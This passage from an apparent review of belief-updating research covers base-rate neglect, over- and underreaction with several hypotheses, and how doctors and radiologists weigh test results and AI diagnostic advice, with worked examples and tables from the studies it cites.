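| Average movement (correct: 23.3) | 14.3 | 32.7 |

Participants had learned the formula linking the two answers and passed a test on it. Showing them their own probability while they made the forecast hardly changed the gap, so slips in a two-step calculation don't seem to explain it. They used different shortcuts for the two questions. They left the prior unchanged 30% of the time when judging the company, but only 22% of the time when forecasting. In 20% of forecasts they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the evidence had settled the matter, and in another 12% they repeated the growth they had just seen.

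The finding that forecasts move more than judgments seems more robust than the finding that forecasts overreact. When Fan and colleagues dropped forecasts that were outside the range from 0 to 100 or moved in the wrong direction, the remaining forecasts no longer overreacted on average, but they still moved more than the judgments. In a version where the evidence was only "up" or "down", which is closer to a recommendation, both underreacted: the average movement was 11.0 for judgments and 14.2 for forecasts, against a correct value of 18.7.

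Bastianello and Imas suggest that the two questions bring different experiences to mind. Their participants associated judging a hidden state with coin tosses and forecasting with company profits. A doctor does both for the same patient when she judges whether he has D and forecasts how ill he will be next month. She might react too little to a recommendation of D when making the diagnosis and more strongly when making the forecast, though these experiments did not involve medical decisions.

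### Whether the format causes the errors

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people reason badly about percentages because percentages are an unnatural format. They recommended natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. In this format, the problem about the doctor's advisor would read, "Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have D, and the advisor names D for 40 of them. It also names D for 63 of the 950 who don't have it. Of the patients for whom it names D, how many have D?"

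The answer is 40 out of 103, or 39%. Counts make this easier because they already include the prior. The 40 already reflects multiplying 0.05 by 0.80, so the reader only has to divide 40 by the sum of 40 and 63. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of this kind, including the cab problem. The students used the right method 16% of the time with ordinary percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

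There are two explanations for why natural frequencies help. Mu and colleagues quote Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued in 1996 that the mind has mechanisms for calculating probabilities, but that these take frequencies as their input. Others think natural frequencies help simply because they leave fewer steps and show which patients belong to which group. The second explanation seems sufficient, since frequencies that don't keep track of a single group, such as "80 out of 100" for the accuracy and "5 out of 100" for the prior, leave all the multiplication to be done.

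Later studies confirmed the improvement but found lower success rates. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that, on average, 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The 10% success rate that Brose and colleagues found without a diagram was also for natural frequencies.

Wording affects people's answers in ways that have nothing to do with probabilities or frequencies. *How People Use Statistics* (2023) reports that answers to famous problems of this kind cluster around several values, and that changing an irrelevant detail shifts the clusters. It proposes that people use only the statistics attached to whatever features catch their attention. A median answer of 80% in the cab problem may therefore reflect a large group who used only the witness's accuracy, rather than a typical person who gave the prior a little weight.

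Format probably explains much of the most extreme base-rate neglect. People gave the prior almost its full weight when Augenblick and colleagues showed it as a number of decks on the screen, and very little when it was a sentence about taxis. The participants and incentives also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Format is a less convincing explanation for people's insensitivity to the strength of evidence, because that appeared with decks of cards, basketball games and market prices.

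### How much the errors cost

People can have the wrong probabilities and still make good choices. If b and d are equal, the posterior odds are the correct odds raised to some power, which leaves them on the same side of 1. The person is too confident or not confident enough, but always picks the more probable hypothesis. Similarly, in the last row of the doctor's table, D and A both fall to 0.33 after a recommendation of D, so they are still tied.

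Mu and colleagues reanalysed four older experiments to measure how much people's errors reduced their chance of choosing correctly. In the two by Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and chose the cage they thought more likely. In the two by Holt and Smith, people reported a probability, and Mu and colleagues assumed that each person would have chosen the cage they rated above 50%. Their measure, decision efficiency, is a person's chance of choosing the right cage divided by the chance they would have if they followed Bayes' rule.

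Efficiency was 96.5% for 79 students in Wisconsin and 96% for 22 people in a Virginia laboratory. Yet only about a third of the Wisconsin students gave the evidence and the prior roughly equal weight, and only 45% of the Virginia group had beliefs that were Bayesian apart from random error. Efficiency was lower in the other two experiments, at 93% for students in California and 91% for online participants. None of the online participants held Bayesian beliefs; 62% gave the prior too much weight relative to the evidence, and the rest gave it too little.

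People also differed a great deal in the other experiments, so an average b or d may describe few of them. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested for a wide range of updating errors in one experiment and found all of them. Certain errors tended to occur in the same people.

The Wisconsin students' choices agreed with Bayes' rule about 82% of the time. Efficiency was high mainly because most of their other choices came when the two cages were almost equally likely, so picking the less likely cage only slightly reduced the chance of being right.

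These percentages are less impressive than they look, because even a poor method scores well. In the California experiment, someone using Bayes' rule would pick the right cage 70% of the time, so someone who tossed a coin, and was right half the time, would be 71% efficient. Someone who ignored the balls and always picked the cage with the higher prior would be about 87% efficient, if the three priors came up equally often. The students' 93% is about halfway between that score and the 100% they would have got by using Bayes' rule.

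The doctor's case is similar. With a b of 0.5, she makes the same choices as when she moved only halfway to the correct posterior, so her accuracy with the 80% advisor is 76%, an efficiency of 95%. With a d of 0.5, she follows every recommendation, which doesn't reduce her accuracy with the 80% advisor but lowers it from 72.5% to 70% with the 70% advisor.

The doctor could also have a language model do the calculation, though she would still have to supply her priors and the advisor's accuracy. When Mu and colleagues gave the cage problem to versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 was 12% less efficient than the Wisconsin students, GPT-4o was slightly more efficient, and o1 came close to 100% efficiency.

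Wrong probabilities do more harm when the decision depends on how likely a disease is, and not just on which disease is most likely. Suppose treatment for D helps a patient who has D as much as it harms one who doesn't, so the treatment threshold is 0.50. After a recommendation of D, the correct probability is 0.39, so the doctor should withhold treatment. A doctor with a d of 0.5 puts the probability at 0.63 and treats. Of every 1,000 patients, she would treat the 103 for whom the advisor names D, helping 40 and harming 63.

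## Does the pattern hold with three or more hypotheses?

The bag, taxi and card problems each involve two hypotheses, but the doctor has four diagnoses. When there are only two hypotheses, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, because they must sum to 1. The doctor, however, can correctly assign B a probability of 0.80 and still divide the remaining 0.20 badly among A, C and D. She also has more to keep in mind, and people can usually attend to only three or four things at once.

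Adding a third hypothesis can also change what the correct answer depends on. Mohrschladt, Baars and Langer, in *Belief updating beyond the two-state setting*, asked 213 people about urns of black and white balls. With two equally likely urns, one 25% black and the other 75% black, each white ball cancels a black one, so a sample of 19 black balls and 14 white ones gives the same evidence as five black balls alone. With a third urn that is half black, this nearly even sample points strongly to that urn. The correct estimate of the share of black balls in the urn it came from is 75% with two urns and 53% with three.

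The median answer was seven points too high with three urns (60%) and nine points too low with two (66%), although the two answers differed by only six points. *Belief Updating Beyond the Two-State Setting* concludes that the well-known finding that people underreact more to larger samples does not carry over from two hypotheses to three.

### From two bags to eleven

The economists Cuimin Ba, Aislinn Bohren and Alex Imas varied the number of hypotheses in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*. They recruited 3,856 people online and gave each of them problems with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 11 bags. Every bag held 100 balls, and the number of red balls differed from bag to bag. Participants saw one ball and then gave a probability for every bag. A participant won $10 if a randomly chosen answer was within 3% of the correct one.

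To compare problems with different numbers of bags, the researchers turned each set of answers into one number, the share of red balls the participant should expect in the chosen bag. Suppose there are two equally likely bags, one with 70% red balls and the other with 30%. The expected share is 50% before the draw and 58% after a red ball, so the correct movement is eight points. Someone whose answers imply 56% has moved only six points, and so has underreacted by 25%.

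The table gives the average result when all the bags were equally likely. A positive figure means that people moved too far.

| Red balls in the reddest bag | 2 bags | 3 bags | 4 bags | 5 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −11% | +54% | +70% | +64% |
| 70 | −7% | +32% | +33% | +45% |
| 80 | −14% | +11% | +11% | +24% |
| 90 | −15% | +7% | +3% | +9% |

People underreacted with two bags, as in most earlier experiments, but a majority overreacted with three, whatever the mix of balls. Most of the change came from adding the third bag, since people overreacted about as much with four bags as with three unless the evidence was weak. Overreaction was greatest with 11 bags, but those bags ranged from 0 to 100 red balls, so the comparison is less direct.

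As they had planned, the researchers left out answers that moved in the wrong direction. This makes people look more reactive than they were, because it removes errors on one side only. With those answers included, people still overreacted to the weakest evidence by 38% to 55% when there were three to five bags. But when the reddest bag held 90 red balls, their average movement was 39% too small with two bags, about right with three, 11% too small with four and 7% too small with five. So including those answers leaves a difference between two bags and more, but removes the overreaction to strong evidence, which is the kind the doctor's advisor provides.

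Part of the difference arises because adding bags changes the correct answer. If we add bags with 60, 50 and 40 red balls to the two bags above, drawing a red ball should raise the expected share of red balls by four points instead of eight. Someone who raises their estimate by six points in both problems therefore underreacts by 25% with two bags and overreacts by 50% with five.

The researchers recognised this problem, and some of their other experiments avoid it. In one, participants received a financial option on a company that was either good or bad. They saw how much the company's share price had risen that month and forecast what the option would pay the next month. The option could pay $0 or $6 for some participants, and $0, $2, $4 or $6 for others. Most people underreacted with two possible payoffs and overreacted with four, although the companies and the evidence were the same.

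The earlier studies they review had mixed results. An experiment with eight distinct hypotheses also found overreaction. Phillips and Edwards found mostly underreaction with ten bags, but these came in only two kinds, so participants could group them. In a third study, people underreacted even though the hidden quantity could be any number between 0 and 1. The three economists suggest that people start from different expectations when the possibilities form a continuous range. The 100 people they asked about such a range expected middle values more than extreme ones.

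### Attention and imprecise calculation

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* proposes a two-stage model to explain the switch from underreaction to overreaction. In the first stage, a person attends too much to the bag most likely to produce a ball of the colour drawn. The model represents this by raising each bag's chance of producing that colour to the power 1 + θ, where θ measures how much attention distorts her view of the evidence. This is the same as setting the weight on the evidence, b, to 1 + θ in Grether's model, so it makes her overreact.

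In the second stage, she calculates imprecisely and falls back part of the way towards giving every bag the same probability. On average,

answer = λ × (result of the first stage) + (1 − λ)/K

where λ is her precision and K is the number of bags. Bayes' rule corresponds to a θ of 0 and a λ of 1. The researchers estimated θ at 0.85 and λ at 0.70. Suppose a red ball comes from one of three equally likely bags, with 90, 50 and 10 red balls.

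| | 90 red | 50 red | 10 red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| After the first stage | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| After both stages | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Second stage alone | 52% | 33% | 15% |

The two stages together, but neither one alone, make her give too much probability to the best and worst bags and too little to the middle one. This pattern is impossible with only two bags, because giving too much to one means giving too little to the other. In the experiments, which used two to five equally likely bags, people's average answers showed the pattern.

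The researchers also scored each model on how much of the predictable pattern in people's answers it captured, from 0% for Bayes' rule to 100% for the best possible prediction. With two bags, imprecise calculation alone scored 100%, so adding attention could not improve the score. With three to five bags, imprecise calculation alone scored only 36%, a more flexible version of it scored 65%, and attention alone scored 0%. Imprecise calculation and attention together scored 92%.

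A flexible enough model can fit any data, so the researchers also tried the two-stage model on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plausible answers. With more than two bags, its prediction error on these sets was only 9% lower than that of Bayes' rule, so flexibility alone does not explain its good fit to real people's answers. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, 70% of people showed both distortions and 16% showed neither.

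### Where people look first

According to the model, people attend to the best-fitting bag, and the researchers tested this by recording clicks. Participants saw a ball and the contents of five bags, and had to click on a bag before they could enter its probability. They clicked first on the best-fitting bag three times as often as on the next most popular one.

Having to click also takes attention, which may explain why overreaction rose from 25% to 43%. People who clicked first on the best-fitting bag overreacted by 54%, compared with 15% for the others. But someone who has already decided on a bag will probably click on it first, so this difference alone does not show that attention caused the overreaction.

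A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers hid the contents of each bag until the participant clicked on it, so nobody could tell in advance which bag fitted best. Participants' first clicks were spread about equally across the five bags, and they gave too much probability to whichever bag they had opened first. On average they underreacted, even though the bags and the information they eventually saw were unchanged. When the researchers highlighted the best-fitting bag in yellow and paid people for their answer about that bag, overreaction returned.

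*The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2025) reports an experiment in which nothing drew attention to a particular hypothesis. People underreacted in both simple and complex problems, and they underreacted more in the complex ones because their calculations became less precise. Adding hypotheses therefore does not always cause overreaction. It may make people rely more on whatever stands out and, when nothing does, calculate less precisely.

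Like the yellow highlight, a recommendation draws attention to one option, so the experiments with a visible cue are closer to the doctor's situation than those without one.

### What happens to the rivals

When the advisor names B, the probabilities of A, C and D should all fall to 27% of their earlier values, but people may not change them at all. In 1985, Robinson and Hastie asked people to judge the suspects in murder mysteries. They found that people given a clue about one suspect often revised only that suspect's probability, so the probabilities no longer added up to 1. Van Wallendael and Hastie found a similar tendency in 1990. A doctor who did this would raise B to 0.80 and leave A at 0.60, a total of 1.40 for two diagnoses that can't both be right.

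The experiments in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* could not reveal this mistake, because participants had to make their answers add up to 100%. Software could prevent it by asking the doctor for all four probabilities and requiring the same total. But she might still divide the total badly, as people did in the experiment by Mohrschladt and colleagues. The table gives the probabilities of the three urns, in order from 25% black to 75% black.

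| Balls drawn | Correct answers | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 black | 17%, 33%, 50% | 17%, 33%, 50% |
| 5 black | 0.4%, 12%, 88% | 5%, 20%, 75% |
| 13 black, 12 white | 1.5%, 94%, 4.5% | 15%, 50%, 25% |

After one ball, the median answers were exactly right, even though most people overreact with three bags. This problem is easy because people only have to rescale 25, 50 and 75 to add up to 100. When people instead estimated the share of black balls in the chosen urn, their median answer after one black ball was 60%. The correct answer was 58.3%, so they moved 20% too far, which is close to what the bag experiments found for evidence of similar strength.

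After five black balls, people gave too little probability to the leading urn and too much to the other two. Of those two, the half-black urn should have been 32 times as probable as the mostly white one, but the median answers made it only four times as probable. People answered as if they set aside a little probability for every urn, however unlikely.

The two-stage model predicts something similar for the doctor. With a θ of 0.85, she would treat a likelihood ratio of 12 as if it were 99, and the second stage would then pull the probabilities of all four diagnoses towards 0.25. After a recommendation of B, she would give B 0.75, A 0.09, and C and D 0.08 each. Her figure for B is close to the correct 0.80, but A should be 0.16, C 0.027 and D 0.013. She would think A barely more likely than C, when it is still six times as likely. If a test then ruled out B, she could waste time on C and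 D before returning to A.

For the named diagnosis, the model gives these probabilities:

| | A, if named | B, if named | C, if named | D, if named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Two-stage model | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

She would underreact when the advisor named A or B and overreact when it named C or D, and the prior would hardly matter. These are predictions for a problem the researchers did not study. She might neglect the prior less than predicted, since that neglect was slight in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues.

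### Ordered bags and unordered diagnoses

Most of these experiments also differ from diagnosis in the evidence they use. The bags can be ordered by how many red balls they hold, and drawing a red ball favours each bag over those with fewer. A recommendation from an advisor whose errors are evenly spread favours the named diagnosis but does not distinguish among the others. Suppose four equally likely bags hold 90, 60, 40 and 10 red balls. Drawing a red ball gives them probabilities of 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. If such an advisor, with an accuracy of 0.45, names one of four equally likely diagnoses, that diagnosis also has a probability of 45%, but the others each have a probability of about 18%.

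So the bag experiments cannot show whether people shrink the probabilities of all the rivals by the same factor, because doing that would be wrong in those experiments. Their measure of overreaction also has no direct equivalent in diagnosis, because it relies on averaging the number of red balls across bags, and diagnoses A, B, C and D can't be averaged. Only their probabilities can be compared.

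Extra bags in the middle of the range make a red ball less informative about the colour of the chosen bag, but a longer list of diagnoses makes a recommendation stronger evidence. In the earlier example, lengthening the list from two diagnoses to twenty raised the correct posterior from 0.17 to 0.80. A doctor who always answered 0.50 would overreact with the short list and underreact with the long one, the reverse of the pattern with bags.

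One experiment in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* comes closer to a recommendation. It used three equally likely bags and balls of three colours, with each colour most common in a different bag. In one version, the bags contained these balls:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Bag 2 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Bag 3 | 35 | 20 | 45 |

This is a confusion matrix. A red ball points to Bag 1, a blue ball to Bag 2 and a green ball to Bag 3, and each is right 45% of the time. The errors are uneven, since a ball from Bag 1 wrongly points to Bag 2 more often than to Bag 3. If they were even, there would be 27.5 balls of each wrong colour. In the other versions, the accuracy was 40% or the errors were uneven in the opposite direction.

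On average, people overestimated the probability of the bag that the colour pointed to by about three percentage points and underestimated the probability of the other two. The researchers also ranked the bags by their share of red balls and reported underreaction when the colour pointed to the middle bag. That result depends on the ranking, which is arbitrary when each colour points to a bag, so the three-point overestimate is more relevant to the doctor.

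The excess is small, and the evidence was weak. With three hypotheses, an accuracy of 0.45 and evenly spread errors would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, compared with 12 for the doctor. People also overreact to weak evidence when there are two hypotheses, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a third one makes a difference. We also can't tell whether people would overreact to an advisor that was right 80% of the time.

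The researchers tested priors that favoured one end of the range only with two bags. In that test, nearly 30% of answers moved in the wrong direction when the ball supported the bag that was already more likely. With three bags, they varied the middle bag's prior and gave the outer two equal priors. People overreacted by 47% when the middle bag's prior was 0.50 and by about 5% when it was 0.20.

In *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Dong, Huang and Yu (2026) describe an experiment that would fill part of this gap. Of 100 projects, 10 are successes, 25 are neutral and 65 are failures. A test is positive for 80% of successes, 45% of neutral projects and 15% of failures. After a positive result, the correct probabilities of success, neutral and failure are 28%, 39% and 34%. The researchers expect some participants to ignore how common each outcome is and rescale 80, 45 and 15 to add up to 100, which gives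 57%, 32% and 11%. They plan to have 240 students answer for 200 rounds with feedback. Only half the students will be told the underlying figures, and the researchers will compare how much each group learns.

The next table compares these designs with the doctor's problem.

| | Hypotheses | What the evidence can be | Priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, main experiments | 2 to 11, ordered | One of two colours | Lopsided only with two bags |
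| The same, three colours | 3, unordered | One of three colours, each pointing to one bag, with uneven errors | Equal |
| Mohrschladt and colleagues | 2 or 3, ordered | Up to 33 balls of two colours | Equal |
| Dong and colleagues (planned) | 2 or 3, ordered | Positive or negative | Unequal |
| The doctor | 4, unordered | One of four names, with evenly spread errors | Unequal |

None of these experiments gives people unequal priors over several unordered hypotheses and then a signal that names one of them, with a stated accuracy and errors spread evenly over the others. The three-colour design could do this with small changes. It would need four bags and four colours, with each bag holding 80 balls of its own main colour and 20 divided as evenly as possible among the other three. This would reproduce the doctor's advisor almost exactly, and a deck of cards could set the priors at 0.60, 0.25,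 0.10 and 0.05.

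## How do doctors and other users respond to test results and AI recommendations?

Doctors interpret test results throughout their careers, but they make some of the same mistakes as people in laboratory experiments who work with a bag or a deck of cards for a few minutes.

In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. In their question, one person in 1,000 has the disease, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and nothing else is known about the person. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones would test positive, along with at most one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95%, which would be about right if half of all people had the disease.

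In practice, doctors have to supply these figures themselves. In a survey published by Daniel Morgan and colleagues in 2021, 553 American practitioners, most of them doctors, estimated the probability of disease in four written cases, before and after a test. The table shows their median estimates after a positive result and the likelihood ratio implied by the change in their estimates.

| Disease and test | Practitioners' estimate | Estimate from evidence | Implied likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio from evidence |
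|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 95% | 46–65% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 50% | 3–9% | 44 | 13–33 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, stress test | 70% | 2–11% | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 80% | 0–8% | 9 | 9 |

All four estimates are too high, but for different reasons. The practitioners gave the urine culture exactly the right weight, but they started from a probability of 20% when the evidence supported 1% at most. With the stress test, they also treated weak evidence as strong, giving it a weight (b) of at least 3. They gave some negative results too little weight. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of cancer to a quarter or less, but the median practitioner didn't lower them at all.

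### Advice from other people

When the advice comes from a person, psychologists usually ask for a numerical estimate, show the advisor's estimate, and ask for a final one. They then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger had people estimate the dates of historical events, then revise their estimates after hearing an advisor's. People typically gave the advice a weight of about 0.30, meaning they moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate to the advisor's. Someone who first guessed 1850 and heard 1890, for example, would settle on about 1862.

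If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, their estimates should get equal weight. Suppose the average squared error of each person's estimate is 100. If one person gives the other's advice a weight of w, the combined estimate has an average squared error of 100(1 − w)² + 100w², which is 50 at a weight of 0.50 and 58 at 0.30. Favouring one's own estimate is therefore a mistake here, but a fairly small one, since a weight of 0.30 still achieves 84% of the possible improvement.

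It is less clear whether this is a mistake in general. A weight of 0.30 is ideal if the advisor's average squared error is a little over twice one's own, and some people have good reason to think it is. But that can't be true of everyone when advisors come from the same population as the people they advise, as they do in many experiments. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the advisor's. This would make their own estimate feel better supported, though the advisor's reasons may be just as good. If two equally accurate people tend to make the same mistakes, averaging their estimates helps less, but equal weights are still best.

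The weight people give to advice also varies a lot around the average. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out in 2009 that people often choose one estimate instead of averaging the two. On many questions they keep their first estimate, and on others they adopt the advisor's.

The measure is harder to interpret when an advisor only names a diagnosis. If we treat a recommendation of B as advice that B is certain, a doctor who correctly raises her probability of B from 0.25 to 0.80 has given the advice a weight of 0.73. The correct weight is 0.87 for a recommendation of A, 0.52 for C and 0.35 for D. An observer who saw her give a recommendation of D a weight of 0.35 might think she was favoring her own opinion too much, even though she had used the advice correctly.

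It may matter little whether people think the advice comes from a person or a machine. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions, with advice from a GPT model that he labelled either an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". The label made no significant difference to the weight they gave the advice, and neither did adding a written justification. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, looked again at data from a 2022 experiment by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave people identical advice under the two labels, and also found similar updating. (DGP stands for data-generating process, the process that produces the advice.)

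### Radiologists and an AI that outperformed most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each of several abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. For some patients they also saw an AI's predictions, the clinical history, or both. Sixty-eight of the radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, and 33 of those 68 waited at least two weeks between readings. Few of the abnormalities have a definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

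The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on 224,316 X-rays. Its only input is the X-ray, and it reports a probability for each abnormality. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it gave the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85% of the time. It scored higher on this measure than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's would have scored 88%.

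When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but they did not become more accurate on average. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason, since they took about 4% longer with the AI and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could also use extra information.

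On average, the gains and losses from using the AI cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a probability near zero, but did harm when that probability was intermediate. Radiologists who were uncertain did better with it, while those already confident that the abnormality was absent did worse. Overall, about 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

### Why the AI made some readings worse

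Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's model to these readings, with the radiologist's own opinion as the prior. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own opinion almost full weight and the AI about a quarter of the weight it should have had.

With a b of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 12 acts like one of 1.9. If our doctor had the same weights as the radiologists and the 80% advisor recommended B, she would give A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.40. She would keep her original diagnosis whatever the advisor said, and would be right 60% of the time, the same as without an advisor.

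This would waste good advice, but it wouldn't make her worse than she was, because someone who only underreacts never switches when she shouldn't. The radiologists got worse on some patients, so they must also have been making another mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI's prediction, based only on the same shadow, is also 30%. The prediction gives her no new information, so she should stay at 30%. But if she treats it as independent, it counts as evidence for the abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of almost 4, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, she would raise her probability to 40%. Giving the AI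 too little weight reduces her error but doesn't eliminate it.

The radiologists did something like this. When the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, they raised their own on average, whereas the best use of the two opinions would have lowered it. The researchers also sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to them:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
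|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than it should go | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Someone who combined the two opinions correctly would have improved in all three groups.

The finding that b is below 1 is more certain than its exact value. The estimate is 0.53 if the model assumes that radiologists allow for the overlap, but that version fits their answers much worse. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. They measured error as disagreement with five specialists, who can be wrong, but the results held up under several other definitions of the right answer.

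### Giving each patient to the doctor or the AI

If doctors are bad at combining their own judgment with an AI's prediction, a hospital can stop asking them to combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out whether it should be read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They counted $10 for a radiologist's time and tried a range of costs for missing an abnormality.

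For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases in which the AI's prediction is uncertain, up to 51% of all cases. In most of the cases they take, they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists could use the prediction perfectly, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with the AI, so better training might do more good than dividing patients between radiologists and the AI.

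In the doctor's example, delegating some diagnoses to the advisor can improve accuracy. Suppose the advisor is right 70% of the time and she gives its advice as much weight as the radiologists did. She then always diagnoses A and is right 60% of the time. The hospital could instead accept every recommendation of A, B or C automatically, and send her the patients for whom the advisor names D, without telling her what it recommended. She would diagnose them with A, and 72.5% of all the diagnoses would be right. This is as good as combining the two sources perfectly, but only because these patients all look the same to her. If her own evidence varied from patient to patient, the hospital would sometimes ignore her when she had good reason to disagree.

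A radiologist who knows that delegation leaves her only the difficult cases may start to read them differently, and the calculation doesn't allow for this. The calculation also covers only one abnormality at a time, though a real patient may have several.

CheXpert is now old. A more accurate program should decide more cases by itself, and giving its advice too little weight would do more harm. We can't tell from the experiment whether radiologists would trust such a program more, but they may come to trust it with practice. In a 2026 study by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists who received feedback while looking for clots in the lungs rejected the AI's advice less often over time, though they still rejected some of it.

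### A dipstick and an AI with the same accuracy

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, told doctors how reliable the AI's predictions were, whereas the radiologists had to judge this for themselves. They sent 372 Danish family doctors six written cases of a possible urinary tract infection. For each case, the doctors gave a probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and gave a new probability. Some doctors saw the result of a urine dipstick, which they use routinely. The others saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory result from the patient's records and the dipstick.

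The dipstick and the AI both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so a positive result should double the odds of infection and a negative one should divide them by three. But the doctors changed their probability estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and only 10.9 after an AI result, 41% less. Much of the gap came from doctors who hardly used the AI. About 34% of those who had the AI changed their estimates by less than three points in most of the cases, compared with 7% of those who had the dipstick.

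These doctors tended to say that they distrusted the tool or couldn't see how it worked. They were more likely to work in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing was no better or worse. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish doctors are rarely sued.

Some caution could be reasonable, because the tool used the patient's past diagnoses and prescriptions, and the written cases had already given the doctors some of this information. A doctor who thinks the AI is partly repeating what she knows should change her probabilities less than she would for a new measurement. But Huang and colleagues regard the tool's data as mostly new to the doctors, and overlap would not easily explain the other mistake they found.

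In Grether's model, the weight on the dipstick was 1.07 for a positive result and 1.12 for a negative one, both close to the correct value of 1. The weights on the AI were 0.87 and 0.55, so a positive AI result multiplied the odds by about 1.8 and a negative one divided them by the same amount. A doctor who started at 50% would go up to 65% after a positive result, when the right answer is 67%, and down to 35% after a negative one, when the right answer is 25%. The doctors acted as if the AI were right 65% of the time whichever result it gave. The doctors who did use the AI responded as strongly to its positive results as to the dipstick's, but they too gave its negative results too little weight.

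Medical schools teach that a negative result from a highly sensitive test is good evidence against a disease, and doctors learn that this applies to the dipstick. They had the same two percentages for the AI, but apparently didn't draw the same conclusion. Augenblick and colleagues found with cards that people tend to underreact to stronger evidence, but this can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected how doctors responded to the dipstick as well.

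The error also affected treatment. After a negative result, doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI. The source made no clear difference after a positive result.

### Two results that overlap

In the second part of the experiment, the doctors read three more cases and saw both the AI and dipstick results, which always agreed. Huang and colleagues told half of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result and the other half that it hadn't. If the AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, and the dipstick 70% and 50%, two independent positive results should multiply the odds by 2 × 1.4, or 2.8. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick, the two results together should multiply the odds only by 2.

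Some doctors saw a more accurate pair of tests. Averaged over the two versions, the results should have changed the odds, and did change them, by these factors:

| | AI has used the dipstick | AI has not used the dipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Two positives, correct | × 2.4 | × 4.2 |
| Two positives, doctors | × 3.1 | × 3.0 |
| Two negatives, correct | ÷ 4.7 | ÷ 10.7 |
| Two negatives, doctors | ÷ 4.1 | ÷ 3.9 |

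The doctors updated by almost the same amount in both groups, although a reminder about the overlap appeared on every screen. Huang and colleagues describe this as correlation neglect, the same error that Enke and Zimmermann found in the laboratory. Doctors who saw two overlapping positives overreacted, as we would expect if they counted the dipstick twice. But those who saw two overlapping negatives still updated slightly too little, because they gave negative results too little weight to begin with. Double counting nearly cancelled this underweighting, as opposite errors sometimes did in Agranov and Reshidi's experiments.

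A redundant result also changed what doctors prescribed. In cases with the same symptoms, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick with a positive AI result as when they saw the AI result alone. The AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so showing it to doctors as well let them count it twice. More than three-quarters of the doctors nevertheless thought it important to see the dipstick separately.

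### Recommendations without a probability

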